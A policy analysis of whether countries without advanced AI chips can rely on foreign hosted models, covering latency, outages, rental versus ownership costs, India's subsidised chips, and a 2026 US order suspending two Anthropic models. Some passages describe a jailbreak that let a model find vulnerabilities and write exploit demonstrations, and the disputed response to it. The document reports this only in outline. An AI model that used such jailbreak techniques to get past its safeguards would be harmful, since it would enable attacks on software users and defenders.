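Some of the project's teams nevertheless cut the delay substantially by using models hosted in the country, mainly in India, and by sending smaller audio files. This is the best evidence here that nearby hosting helps an ordinary civilian service, but the study does not show which part of the system caused most of the delay. File size alone can add seconds of delay on a weak mobile connection. Ten seconds of uncompressed speech takes up about 320 kilobytes, which takes 2.6 seconds to upload at one megabit a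 second. Ookla (2026), which compared mobile networks in 22 markets, found that upload capacity, delay on busy networks and the route to the cloud mattered more for AI than download speed.

Delay caused by distance is most noticeable when the computing takes very little time. A search service for Islamic texts had a median response time of 24 milliseconds in the Middle East and Europe but 403 in Asia and the Pacific, according to *Efficient and Versatile Model for Multilingual Information Retrieval of Islamic Text* (2025). A new model had cut the Asia-Pacific figure from 765, and the developers expected further gains to require servers closer to users. A wait of 0.4 seconds is irritating, but a search engine is still usable. Models this quick are usually small enough to run on ordinary servers, so a country could host them without advanced AI chips.

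Distance rules out remote AI for machines that must react within about 20 milliseconds, such as a robot correcting its balance. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel to a data centre 1,000 km away and back, which leaves about 10 for the computing and the local network. In an older study of round trips to the nearest cloud region, Corneo found that users in only 24 countries could reliably get a response within about 20 milliseconds, the limit for virtual reality. In 125 countries they mostly could not. Users in 140 countries could reliably get a response within about 100 milliseconds, the point where people begin to notice a delay.

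A robot therefore needs its fastest controls on board, even in a country with many data centres. In *Edge-First Language Model Inference*, Jang and Morabito (2025) ran language models on small Nvidia computers of the kind used in drones and robots. A model with 7 billion weights produced its first token in 0.28 seconds, compared with 0.71 seconds for GPT-4 in the cloud. It answered 91 percent of a set of school maths questions correctly, compared with 97 percent for GPT-4.

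Even 0.28 seconds is fourteen times too long for keeping a robot balanced, so the robot would use a much simpler program for that and the language model to decide what to do next. The small computers in this test are too slow to count as advanced AI chips under the US controls, but Iran and some other embargoed states face much wider bans on American goods.

### Measured delays to the nearest data centres

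AFRICLOUD, a company that sells cloud hosting in Africa, published its shortest round-trip times to networks across the continent. The table compares three of these times, taken from Ajao's *African Last-Mile Latency*, with the minimum round-trip time over a perfectly straight cable to each country's largest city.

| Route | Straight-line distance | Theoretical minimum | Best measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
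| Morocco to Lisbon | 600 km | 6 ms | 11 ms |
| Uganda to Johannesburg | 3,000 km | 30 ms | 62 ms |
| Nigeria to Lisbon | 3,800 km | 38 ms | 70 ms |

Real times are about twice the minimum, because cables take detours and equipment adds delay. Ajao's *Serve 42 African Markets From One Cloud Account* reports that in August 2026 the company could reach 42 of the 53 African countries it tested in under 70 milliseconds from Lisbon, Lagos or Johannesburg. These are a seller's best-case figures, and they measure delay to ordinary servers. In 2025 the major clouds' only African AI chips were in South Africa, so a Nigerian request for a large model would probably go on from Lisbon to a bigger European site, adding perhaps 20 or 30 milliseconds.

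Doubling the minimum gives a rough estimate for other regions. The delay would be about 40 milliseconds from Dhaka to Mumbai and about 70 from Lima to São Paulo. Many users will have longer delays because their provider may not run the model they want at the nearest site. Jang and Morabito measured network delays to ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity from several parts of the world and found that they ranged from 48 to several hundred milliseconds. Dang and Mohan (2021) used 115,000 measuring points in 140 countries and found much slower cloud access in Africa and South America than in North America. Still, a 300-millisecond delay would add only about 5 percent to the 5.5-second answer in the example.

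A domestic data centre isn't necessarily closer to users than a foreign one. The Indonesian city of Medan is about 600 km from Singapore and 1,400 km from Jakarta, so under the formula, Singapore is the better location for a speech service in Medan. Delay is therefore a reason to put small chips in machines and large ones in each region of the world, but rarely a reason for every state to have its own AI data centre. Delay doesn't prevent hospitals, banks or schools from using foreign models for text, which covers most of the uses that the narrowness argument is meant to protect.

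### Cable failures and power cuts

A broken cable can stop all of these uses at once. The table lists some failures from 2026. The figures for Congo, Cuba and Paraguay come from *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) by Cloudflare, an internet company that handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites and can detect when a country's traffic falls. The figures for Saint Lucia come from Ohlsen's *Natural disasters and government interference*, and those for Pakistan come from Faisal's *Pakistan's Internet Back to Normal as PTA Restores Faulty SMW5 Undersea Cable* (2026).

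| Country and month | Cause | Fall in traffic | Time to repair or recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republic of Congo, January | Submarine cable fault | 82% | 2.5 days |
| Saint Lucia, June | Fibre cut near the island | About 60% | 20 hours |
| Pakistan, November | Submarine cable fault | Up to 36% | 10 days |
| Paraguay, February | Power transmission failure | Up to 72% | 3 hours |
| Cuba, mid-March | Collapse of the national grid | About 65% | Over 30 hours |

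Pakistan's repair took the longest, but operators limited the disruption by sending traffic over other international cables, according to The Express Tribune's *PTA fixes submarine cable fault as internet connectivity returns to normal* (2026). The same cable had failed in July, when the repair took about two days. Disruption is worse in countries with fewer alternative cables. Damage to a single cable between Syria and Egypt severely disrupted the internet across Syria, according to Telecompaper's *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption*.

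Text-based AI needs so little network capacity that it can keep working through a partial failure if operators give it priority. The hospital in the earlier example, which summarises 1,000 files a day at 10,000 tokens each, would send about 40 megabytes of English text a day, roughly the size of a minute of high-definition video. A modest satellite link could carry that, where the law allows one and the hospital can afford it.

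A domestic data centre would keep working through a cable failure, and people in the country could still reach it. But it would need electricity, which in some countries fails more often than the cables do. *Cloudflare records 49 global internet disruptions in Q3* (Lagonsin, 2026) attributes 14 of the 49 disruptions between July and September to power cuts, 19 to government shutdowns and five to natural disasters. That leaves at most 11 for cable damage, war and technical faults combined. The count excludes many smaller outages and counts a three-hour failure the same as a ten-day one.

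Cuba's grid collapsed three times in March 2026, disrupting the internet for about 74 hours in total, a tenth of the month. Generators can keep a data centre running, fairly easily if it is small. Sixty-four H100s with their cooling draw about 100 kilowatts, so a 30-hour power cut would use less than 1,000 litres of diesel. The 50,000 or so H100s that the Diffusion Framework would have allowed a capped country would need nearly 700,000 litres. In either case, many users would have no power for their computers and routers.

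Local hosting also does not always keep services available during a government internet shutdown. When Uganda ordered mobile operators to suspend public internet access before its January election, traffic through the country's exchange point fell from about 72 gigabits a second to one. Most Ugandan users would have lost access to data centres in Uganda as well as to foreign ones. Iran's shutdown, which began in February and lasted 88 days, left some approved sites open to selected users, so a model hosted in Iran might have remained available to them.

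Local data centres can fail too. In March 2026 drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon advised customers to back up their data or move to other regions, and at the end of April its Emirati region still could not serve them reliably. An Emirati company would have been safer with a copy of its systems abroad, though a Congolese hospital in January would have been better off with a local model. A hospital or power company that cannot stop work for two days needs a second way to run a model. For many of them, a few local chips running an open-weight model would be enough during an outage.

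## The price of renting compared with building

Foreign AI that is lawful, fast and reliable still has to be affordable. Renting is cheaper than building when demand is small or irregular, while owning is cheaper when demand is heavy and steady. At late-2026 prices, owning can pay off with only a few dozen chips in constant use, which is far more than a hospital needs but far fewer than a country needs.

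### What an owned chip costs per hour

A chip-hour is one AI chip available for one hour. For an owner, the cost of each hour of useful work is:

cost per used hour = (capital × annual capital charge + energy + staff and site) ÷ (8,760 × utilisation)

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and utilisation is the share of them in which the chip does useful work. The other terms can be filled in for the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips:

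- Capital is the price of the chip with its share of the server, network and installation. From recent purchase orders, Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) estimates $5.68 million for an installed rack, or $78,900 per chip.
- The annual capital charge spreads that sum over the chip's life, with interest. Epoch AI uses 0.24 for a large American cloud company's servers, about what a five-year loan at 6.5 percent would cost each year.
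- Energy is the electricity for the chip and its cooling. A rack drawing 140 kilowatts, plus 20 percent for cooling and other overheads, uses about $2,040 of electricity per chip each year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.
- Staff and site come to roughly $5,000 per chip. Most of this is rent for data-centre space, about $318,000 a year per rack at North American rates, which normally exclude electricity. The rest is a rough allowance for staff and upkeep, based on Epoch AI's running costs for a very large site.

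The total is about $26,000 per chip each year. The table shows how the cost per used hour changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | 80% utilisation | 30% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | $3.71 | $9.88 |
| Electricity at 20 cents | $4.00 | $10.66 |
| 15% interest over five years | $4.36 | $11.64 |
| Both | $4.65 | $12.41 |

Doubling the electricity price raises the cost by only 8 percent, because capital makes up almost three-quarters of it. A hot climate adds less. In *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026) assume that cooling and other overheads raise a site's power use to 1.8 times that of its computers, compared with 1.2 times at a new large data centre. That would add about 15 cents an hour.

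Interest matters more, and poorer countries usually pay more of it. The World Bank notes that domestic investors there may lack the money for data centres, while political and economic risks deter foreign ones. The cost also depends heavily on how long the chips last. Epoch AI's model puts the annual cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $8.5 billion, or about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years.

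Large cloud companies start with a cost advantage. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts their cost of owning a GB300 chip at $2.31 an hour in July 2026, while the buyer in the example pays $2.97 for every hour of the year, before allowing for idle time.

### Rental prices in 2026

The closest rental match to these chips is the B300. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) puts its median list price in November 2026 at $9.32 an hour on demand, which lets the customer stop at any time, and $5.02 an hour reserved for a longer period. The older H100 cost $3.92 on demand and $3.26 reserved.

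An owner whose chips are busy 30 percent of the time therefore pays slightly more than the on-demand price, and one whose chips are busy 80 percent of the time pays less than half of it. Owning and renting on demand cost the same at about 32 percent utilisation. A customer who reserves chips pays for idle hours too, so the owner's $2.97 is cheaper than the reserved price of $5.02 at any level of use, provided that the owner wants the chip for all five years.

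List rental prices exaggerate the cost advantage of owning. In mid-October, an index of actual H100 deals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If B300 customers got a similar discount, owners would need about 41 percent utilisation to match the cost of on-demand rental.

Rents also change quickly. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, one-year H100 contracts cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in early 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025, then rose to $2.00 to $2.70 by March 2026. On-demand H100s had sold out in February. Tunguz (2026) reports that rents for the newer B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks that spring. A hospital system that had budgeted for B200s at $2.31 would have had to halve its use or double its spending.

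Owning chips protects against such rises but exposes the owner to falling prices. The rental value of H100s bought in 2023 fell by almost half in two years. A renter could have moved to the lower price when the contract ended.

### When owning becomes cheaper

A full GB300 rack costs the owner in the example about $1.87 million a year. The same money would rent 23 B300 chips around the clock at the on-demand list price, or 43 at the reserved price. Owning a rack is therefore cheaper for a user who needs more than 23 chips on average and would otherwise rent on demand, or more than 43 if demand is steady enough to rent at the reserved price.

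Small owners have trouble reaching this point because some costs are almost as high for a small site as for a large one. Two engineers at $50,000 each would add 5 percent to the cost of running a rack, but almost half to the cost of an eight-chip server. An owner also needs enough chips for its busiest hour. If a tax office needs 40 chips during working hours and none at night or on weekends, its utilisation is about 24 percent, and each used hour costs $12.47. A foreign cloud can sell the hours one customer leaves idle to customers in other time zones.

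The cloud also suits occasional heavy work, such as fine-tuning a model for two weeks. Customers pay even less if they let the provider interrupt their work at short notice. Sarı finds that the typical discount for this is 46 percent on the newest chips. Interruptible computing suits a job that saves its progress, but not a system that a hospital's emergency department relies on.

Owning is cheaper than renting when a country needs several thousand chips. A country that needed 10,000 B300s continuously would pay $180 million more a year to reserve them at list prices than to own them on the terms in the example. A customer that large would negotiate a discount on renting, but it could also buy chips for less. These figures exclude the expected loss from a cutoff of access, which would make renting less attractive.

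If an excluded state cannot import the chips, however, its large users have to keep renting compute even after owning it would have become cheaper. The chip limit then costs them the difference, even if foreign access works perfectly.

### What hosted models cost

Providers of hosted models charge by the token, and usually charge more for tokens the model generates (output) than for tokens in the prompt (input). In March 2023, OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4. For a task with eight times as much input as output, the average price was about $33 per million tokens.

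SemiAnalysis estimates that a similar mix in 2026 costs $0.67 per million tokens on GB300 chips running a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model with 1.6 trillion weights. This is a large owner's computing cost, so a provider would charge more. Even at five times that cost, the price would be about a tenth of GPT-4's in 2023, and the newer model is much more capable.

At that assumed price of $3.35 per million tokens, the hospital from the earlier examples, which processes 1,000 files a day, would pay about $12,000 a year. A data centre serving only one hospital could not match that. Three hundred such hospitals would pay $3.7 million a year, about twice the yearly cost of a GB300 rack. Based on the SemiAnalysis figures, one rack could process about six billion tokens a day at full load, twice what the hospitals need. Sharing one rack would cost them $1.71 per million tokens.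 Adding a second rack as a backup would raise that to $3.42, close to the price of renting.

The best closed models generally cost more. Bills can also grow even as token prices fall, because AI agents work in many steps and may reread their material at each one. An agent that makes 200 calls and reads 50,000 tokens each time uses ten million tokens, which would cost $33.50 at the same price of $3.35 per million tokens, unless the provider discounted repeated text.

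### Why the same price weighs more in poorer countries

Low wages reduce what an AI service is worth to an employer. A clerk on $200 a month takes almost four working days to earn $33.50, while an American programmer on $60 an hour takes just over half an hour. An employer in a poor country may therefore find the agent too expensive even if it does the job well. The price matters much less for short tasks. Summarising one 10,000-token file would cost about three cents, which the clerk earns in less than two minutes.

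Most large providers set their prices in dollars, so if the local currency loses a fifth of its value, the bill in that currency rises by a quarter. Taxes add to the bill, and Kenya's standard value-added tax, for example, is 16 percent. Companies can often reclaim such a tax, but hospitals and schools that do not charge it to their own users often cannot.

A country that builds its own compute still needs dollars to import chips, but it makes most of the payment at the start. A ministry that buys chips with local-currency loans knows most of its costs for five years, while one that rents is exposed to the exchange rate every month. A poor state may still prefer to rent if it cannot raise several million dollars at once.

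Using a language other than English can raise the bill further. A program called a tokenizer divides text into tokens for the model to process, and tokenizers built mainly from English text break many other languages into smaller pieces. The customer then pays for more tokens to convey the same meaning, and the model takes longer to write its answer.

This penalty used to be severe. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, it showed how a new tokenizer handled one short passage in several languages:

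| Language | Tokens before | Tokens with GPT-4o | Compared with English, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 | – |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 | 3.3 times, then 1.3 times |
| Telugu | 159 | 45 | 5.9 times, then 1.9 times |

A single passage chosen by the seller is weak evidence, and other developers have their own tokenizers. But the change shows that much of the penalty came from tokenizer design and that a provider can reduce it without lowering its price per token. Owning chips does not remove the remaining penalty, because an open-weight model with a poor tokenizer also needs more computing for Telugu than for English. A model designed for local languages can help, whether it runs at home or abroad.

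### India's subsidised chips

The IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (a little over $1 billion), shows how hard it can be to keep publicly supported chips in use. Private cloud companies approved by the government supply most of the chips and install them in India, and the government pays part of the bill for approved users.

By March 2026 the scheme listed 38,231 chips at around 65 rupees (about $0.70) an hour, IANS (2026) reported from parliament. The best chips cost more. The lowest bid for an H100 was around 140 rupees ($1.50) an hour, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The personal site veda.ng, which collects official and press figures on the scheme, reports that the state pays about 40 percent of users' bills. A start-up would then pay about 84 rupees ($0.90) an hour for an H100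 that rents for three or four times as much elsewhere.

Despite the low price, users were running only 7,418 of the 33,099 chips that the companies had committed, or 22 percent, according to press figures collected by veda.ng. The government had assigned 12,638. Some committed chips may not have been installed yet, so the share of working chips in use could be higher. Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes the low use to slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money. If an owner's chips were busy only 22 percent of the time, each used hour would cost 3.6 times as much as at 80 percent.

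By August the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million chip-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is only ten days of work for each listed chip. The total probably leaves out the largest grants, since one developer, Sarvam AI, reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, or almost 18 million chip-hours. Sarvam has since launched models with 30 billion and 105 billion weights, so the scheme has produced new models, which chatbot subscriptions could not have done.

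In October a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake" in India. The government now plans to let the cloud companies sell their spare computing to customers abroad. In the latest round, which covers 10,000 more chips, it will also buy five years of chip time in advance. This makes the investment safer for the companies, but taxpayers will bear the cost if the chips go unused.

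Two weeks later, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian AI developers were struggling to secure chips, memory and power. Both accounts can be true, because a chip on a government list is of little use to a start-up that cannot get approval in time, or that needs a newer chip or a larger cluster.

Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that India should spend the money on data in its own languages, because computing gets cheaper without public help and chips soon become outdated. The rise in rents in 2026 weakens the claim that computing gets cheaper, at least for buyers who needed chips that year. The point about outdated chips still holds, and low use strengthens it, because a chip loses value even when nobody uses it.

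India could import these chips. Even the Diffusion Framework's cap, equal to about 50,000 H100s, would have left room for the listed 38,231 if private companies had bought few others. India's main difficulty was matching chips to users. An excluded state that gained access to chips could have the same problem, so the savings from owning them depend on having enough organised demand.

### Whether providers could overcharge captive customers

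Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's chip-ownership data. A customer that can build its own capacity has some protection from high prices, because it will eventually leave a provider that charges much more than the cost of owning. An excluded state cannot build, so it has to rely on competition between providers to keep the price down.

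How well that works depends on how difficult and expensive it is to switch. Moving ordinary requests from one hosted model to another may require only changing software settings and running tests. Leaving a cloud that holds a hospital's records, security settings and custom software can take months, and the hospital usually can't take a closed model it has fine-tuned with it. The World Bank also lists fees for moving data out and reliance on a provider's own tools among the disadvantages of cloud services.

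A provider can take advantage of this by giving captive countries smaller discounts or charging them more for support, without publishing a higher price. Buyers would find this hard to detect because large contracts are usually secret. However, the argument is based on the structure of the market, not on documented cases of providers charging excluded states more.

Competition helps limit what providers can charge in much of this market. Sarı tracks 75 companies that rent out chips, and their on-demand prices for an H200 range from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour. The most expensive offers may include better service, but customers can choose a cheaper provider. Open weights have a similar effect on the price of hosted models. Any company with enough chips can serve DeepSeek's model, so competitors can undercut a provider that charges far above cost for it.

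Chinese cloud companies add to the pressure on prices, and they can build cheaply at home. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the cost of building a data centre in China at $5.5 million to $6.5 million per megawatt, with lower labour costs and shorter building times than in the United States. Even where American providers have no Chinese rival, they have to consider that one might enter the market.

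This protection is weaker when chips are scarce everywhere, as in early 2026, because rivals have little spare capacity to offer a customer who wants to leave. US controls also limit how many advanced chips Chinese providers can obtain. Competition from open-weight models helps users least when they need the best closed models. A school or an ordinary hospital can usually switch to a cheaper model that is good enough, but a company whose product depends on the strongest model has much less choice.

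## The risk that service is cut off

Foreign AI is a poor substitute for domestic chips if it could be cut off without warning, even if it is cheap and fast. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny its two newest models to all foreigners, and the company switched them off for everyone. The models returned in less than three weeks, and most users had other models to use in the meantime.

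### Five causes of a cutoff

The cause of a cutoff affects how much warning users get and whether changing providers helps.

| Cause | Who decides | Example | Warning given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order by the provider's government | Officials of the supplier state | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | None |
| Compliance with sanctions | Officials choose the target, and the provider decides how broadly to comply | Nayara Energy and Microsoft, July 2025 | Almost none |
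| The provider's own policy | The provider | OpenAI's block on API traffic from China, July 2024 | About two weeks |
| Shortage of capacity | The provider, by choosing whom to serve first | On-demand H100s selling out, February 2026 | None |
| Business failure | Owners, creditors and courts | None so far among the leading US developers | – |

A second provider is a good remedy if the first one changes its policy or goes bankrupt. It helps less in a shortage, when other providers may also lack capacity, and least against a government order that covers all of them.

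Business failure is a real possibility because the leading developers spend far more than they earn. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that these companies depend on investors staying confident, and that Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in May 2026. They think another company would probably buy a failing developer, so its models would survive, but prices and the pace of improvement might change. For a hospital using those models, the effect would be more like a steep price rise than a loss of service.

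### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, with the same underlying model but different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its filters passed requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations that would use it to find and repair software flaws, through a programme called Project Glasswing. About 200 firms already had access to Mythos through the programme, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

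At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order took effect immediately and covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

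### What the two sides said about the danger

The government acted on a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. In his account, the jailbreak gave users something close to a working cyber weapon, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the export control was a last resort after the company refused.

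Anthropic disputes nearly all of this. It says officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details, according to Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic policy. The company says the jailbreak mostly consisted of giving Fable 5 some code and asking it to fix the flaws. The model found several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

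Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. Anthropic showed the research to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who concluded that the controls harmed US cybersecurity by taking a useful tool away from defenders.

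Anthropic stood to benefit from these results, but its claim is specific and outsiders can check it by running the older models. The government has published nothing comparable. It may also have acted because officials feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, as one report suggested, though Tech Policy Press cautions that this account rests on a single source. On the public evidence, the jailbreak was a weak reason for withdrawing a model worldwide.

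Some also suspect that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills, and that Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The motive matters to foreign customers choosing a backup. Another American provider would be a fairly safe choice if the government was retaliating against one company, but if it feared the models' abilities, that provider's next model could be restricted too. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, which suggests that the concern went beyond Anthropic.

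### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Officials can send one without public notice or comment. They had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never before to control access to a running AI model.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement where goods or technology might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither had ever been the basis for a worldwide requirement that covered every foreigner.

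The larger doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export at all. As the Bureau of Industry and Security's earlier opinions on cloud computing show, it had long treated remote use of software as outside its rules. Rozenshtein considers three things the government might be trying to control:

- The weights are the clearest case, but API customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees.
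- Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology, if they contain information needed for a cyberattack. This would justify blocking those answers, and would justify blocking all access only if the filters did not work.
- Any use of the model might count as an export. This fits the order best but has the least support in earlier practice. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act also suggests that many lawmakers thought the government lacked this power.

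The government could reply that access lets a foreign developer copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because of how US rules treat a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program does not count as exporting its source code, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct that code from the program.

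No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned. The same legal theory could therefore be used to justify another letter. Even if a court eventually rejected the theory, the ruling would do little to protect a foreign hospital, because a lawsuit takes weeks or months and the cutoff took hours.

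### Exemptions and restoration

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. All the partners were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The letter did not lift the restrictions on Fable 5, the model ordinary customers used.

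The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Lutnick confirmed the decision on X, writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

The restored service was slightly different. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Customers who bought Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to restore it there. Subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on the model until 7 July, and after that they needed usage credits.

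In July, CNBC's sources said that officials were still influencing releases by deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made. A White House official denied that the White House approved private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). If CNBC's sources are right, a foreign buyer of the best models may need Washington's consent even when no formal export control applies.

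### How allies reacted

The European Union had particular reason to be angry. Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the order ended that offer within days. The matter overshadowed the discussion of AI when the leaders of the G7, a group of large wealthy democracies, met in France soon afterward.

Newsday (2026) reported that French President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that US officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist". He warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched access off like a light, and he promised more money for France's industry. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, appealed to shared interests, since Europe and the United States use each other's technology and have connected financial systems.

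Other European politicians drew a harsher conclusion. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on foreign technology can be "unplugged overnight", as quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, called for Europe to build its own frontier models. According to CEPA's Marta Granados Hernández, even the most pro-technology members of parliament treated the order as a wake-up call.

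The presidential memorandum on national-security AI, signed a week before the order, required US agencies to ensure that no company could disable a system they depend on. Just Security observes that the government then made Anthropic disable systems that allies depended on, which is what the memorandum was meant to prevent at home.

Lutnick offered the G7 a scheme to give "trusted partners" privileged access to frontier models. This might have protected Germany or Japan, but Washington would still have been free to remove a country from the scheme. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, reports that a senior EU official later asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models but received no commitment.

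### What users lost and what they kept

When Anthropic disabled Fable 5, sessions in progress ended with an error. 9to5Mac reported that new sessions ran on Opus 4.8 or another model the user had chosen. Software that called Fable through the API also received errors until its developers switched it to a different model. Anthropic's other models kept working, as did those of OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers.

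A hospital that summarised patient files with Fable could therefore have resumed work once somebody changed a setting and checked the results. The summaries might have been slightly worse. For this kind of use, the June order was a nuisance, which supports the view that foreign AI is fairly dependable as long as several models are available.

Users who needed the strongest model lost more. Legion told the court that each day of the ban disrupted its product and idled its engineers. Firms that compete on having the best model plausibly suffered, though a company seeking damages or an injunction has reason to stress its losses. Security teams abroad lost a tool for finding flaws, while attackers could keep using whatever tools they had.

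A similar order in future would probably do more harm, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few organisations could have built important systems around it. After two years of use, a bank might have tested, customised and obtained regulatory approval for one model, and replacing it could take months.

Because Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, it had to shut out its domestic customers too, which gave them strong reason to press for a reversal. Providers already routinely block whole countries, which is much easier than checking nationalities, so an order against a single country would probably not affect American users. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider controls for checking users' nationality. If companies adopt such controls, a future order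 against all foreigners could spare Americans too.

### Earlier cutoffs

Three older cases involving email, office software and cloud services show how sanctions can interrupt access to a foreign service, and how much these interruptions can vary.

On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner that is 49 percent owned by the Russian company Rosneft. Four days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services, although the refiner was operating legally in India and neither India nor the United States had imposed those sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about eight days after suspending them. Companies in an excluded state may therefore have to worry about the laws of any place where their provider does business.

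The facts of the International Criminal Court case are disputed. President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court, but acknowledged that Khan had lost access to its services and that it had been in contact with the court about this. It did not say who made the decision. Either way, the sanctions cost Khan access to his usual email, while his colleagues kept theirs. In October the German press reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source product.

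In Russia, the cutoff took more than two years. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Amazon stopped accepting new cloud customers from Russia and Microsoft suspended new sales there, but many existing customers stayed. The EU banned the supply of certain business software to Russian companies in December 2023, and in March 2024 Microsoft and Amazon moved to suspend cloud services for corporate customers. US sanctions now also cover some cloud services. Russian companies had time to copy their data and move to domestic clouds, which Russia, unlike many smaller states, already had. But companies that lost service had no indication of when it would return.

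A cutoff that comes with little warning may be shorter than one announced well in advance. Nayara had almost no time to prepare but got its email back in about a week. Russian companies had time to prepare, but their loss of service might be permanent.

### Estimating the expected loss

A government deciding how seriously to take this risk can start with a simple estimate:

expected annual loss = probability of a cutoff in a year × duration in days × daily loss net of fallback

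The fallback is whatever users can do when service is cut off, such as switching to another model or returning to manual work. If a country would lose $200 million a day with no fallback, and switching to other models would prevent three-quarters of that loss, the net loss is $50 million a day. With a 5 percent chance of a 20-day cutoff each year, the expected annual loss is 0.05 × 20 × $50 million = $50 million.

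The duration in this example is close to the June order's, but the other numbers are invented. The next table also uses invented numbers. It shows how much the answer depends on the kind of cutoff.

| Kind of cutoff | Chance per year | Duration | Net daily loss | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, with good alternatives | 20% | 18 days | $2 million | $7.2 million |
| All American models | 5% | 20 days | $50 million | $50 million |
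| All foreign AI, for a year | 1% | 365 days | $100 million | $365 million |

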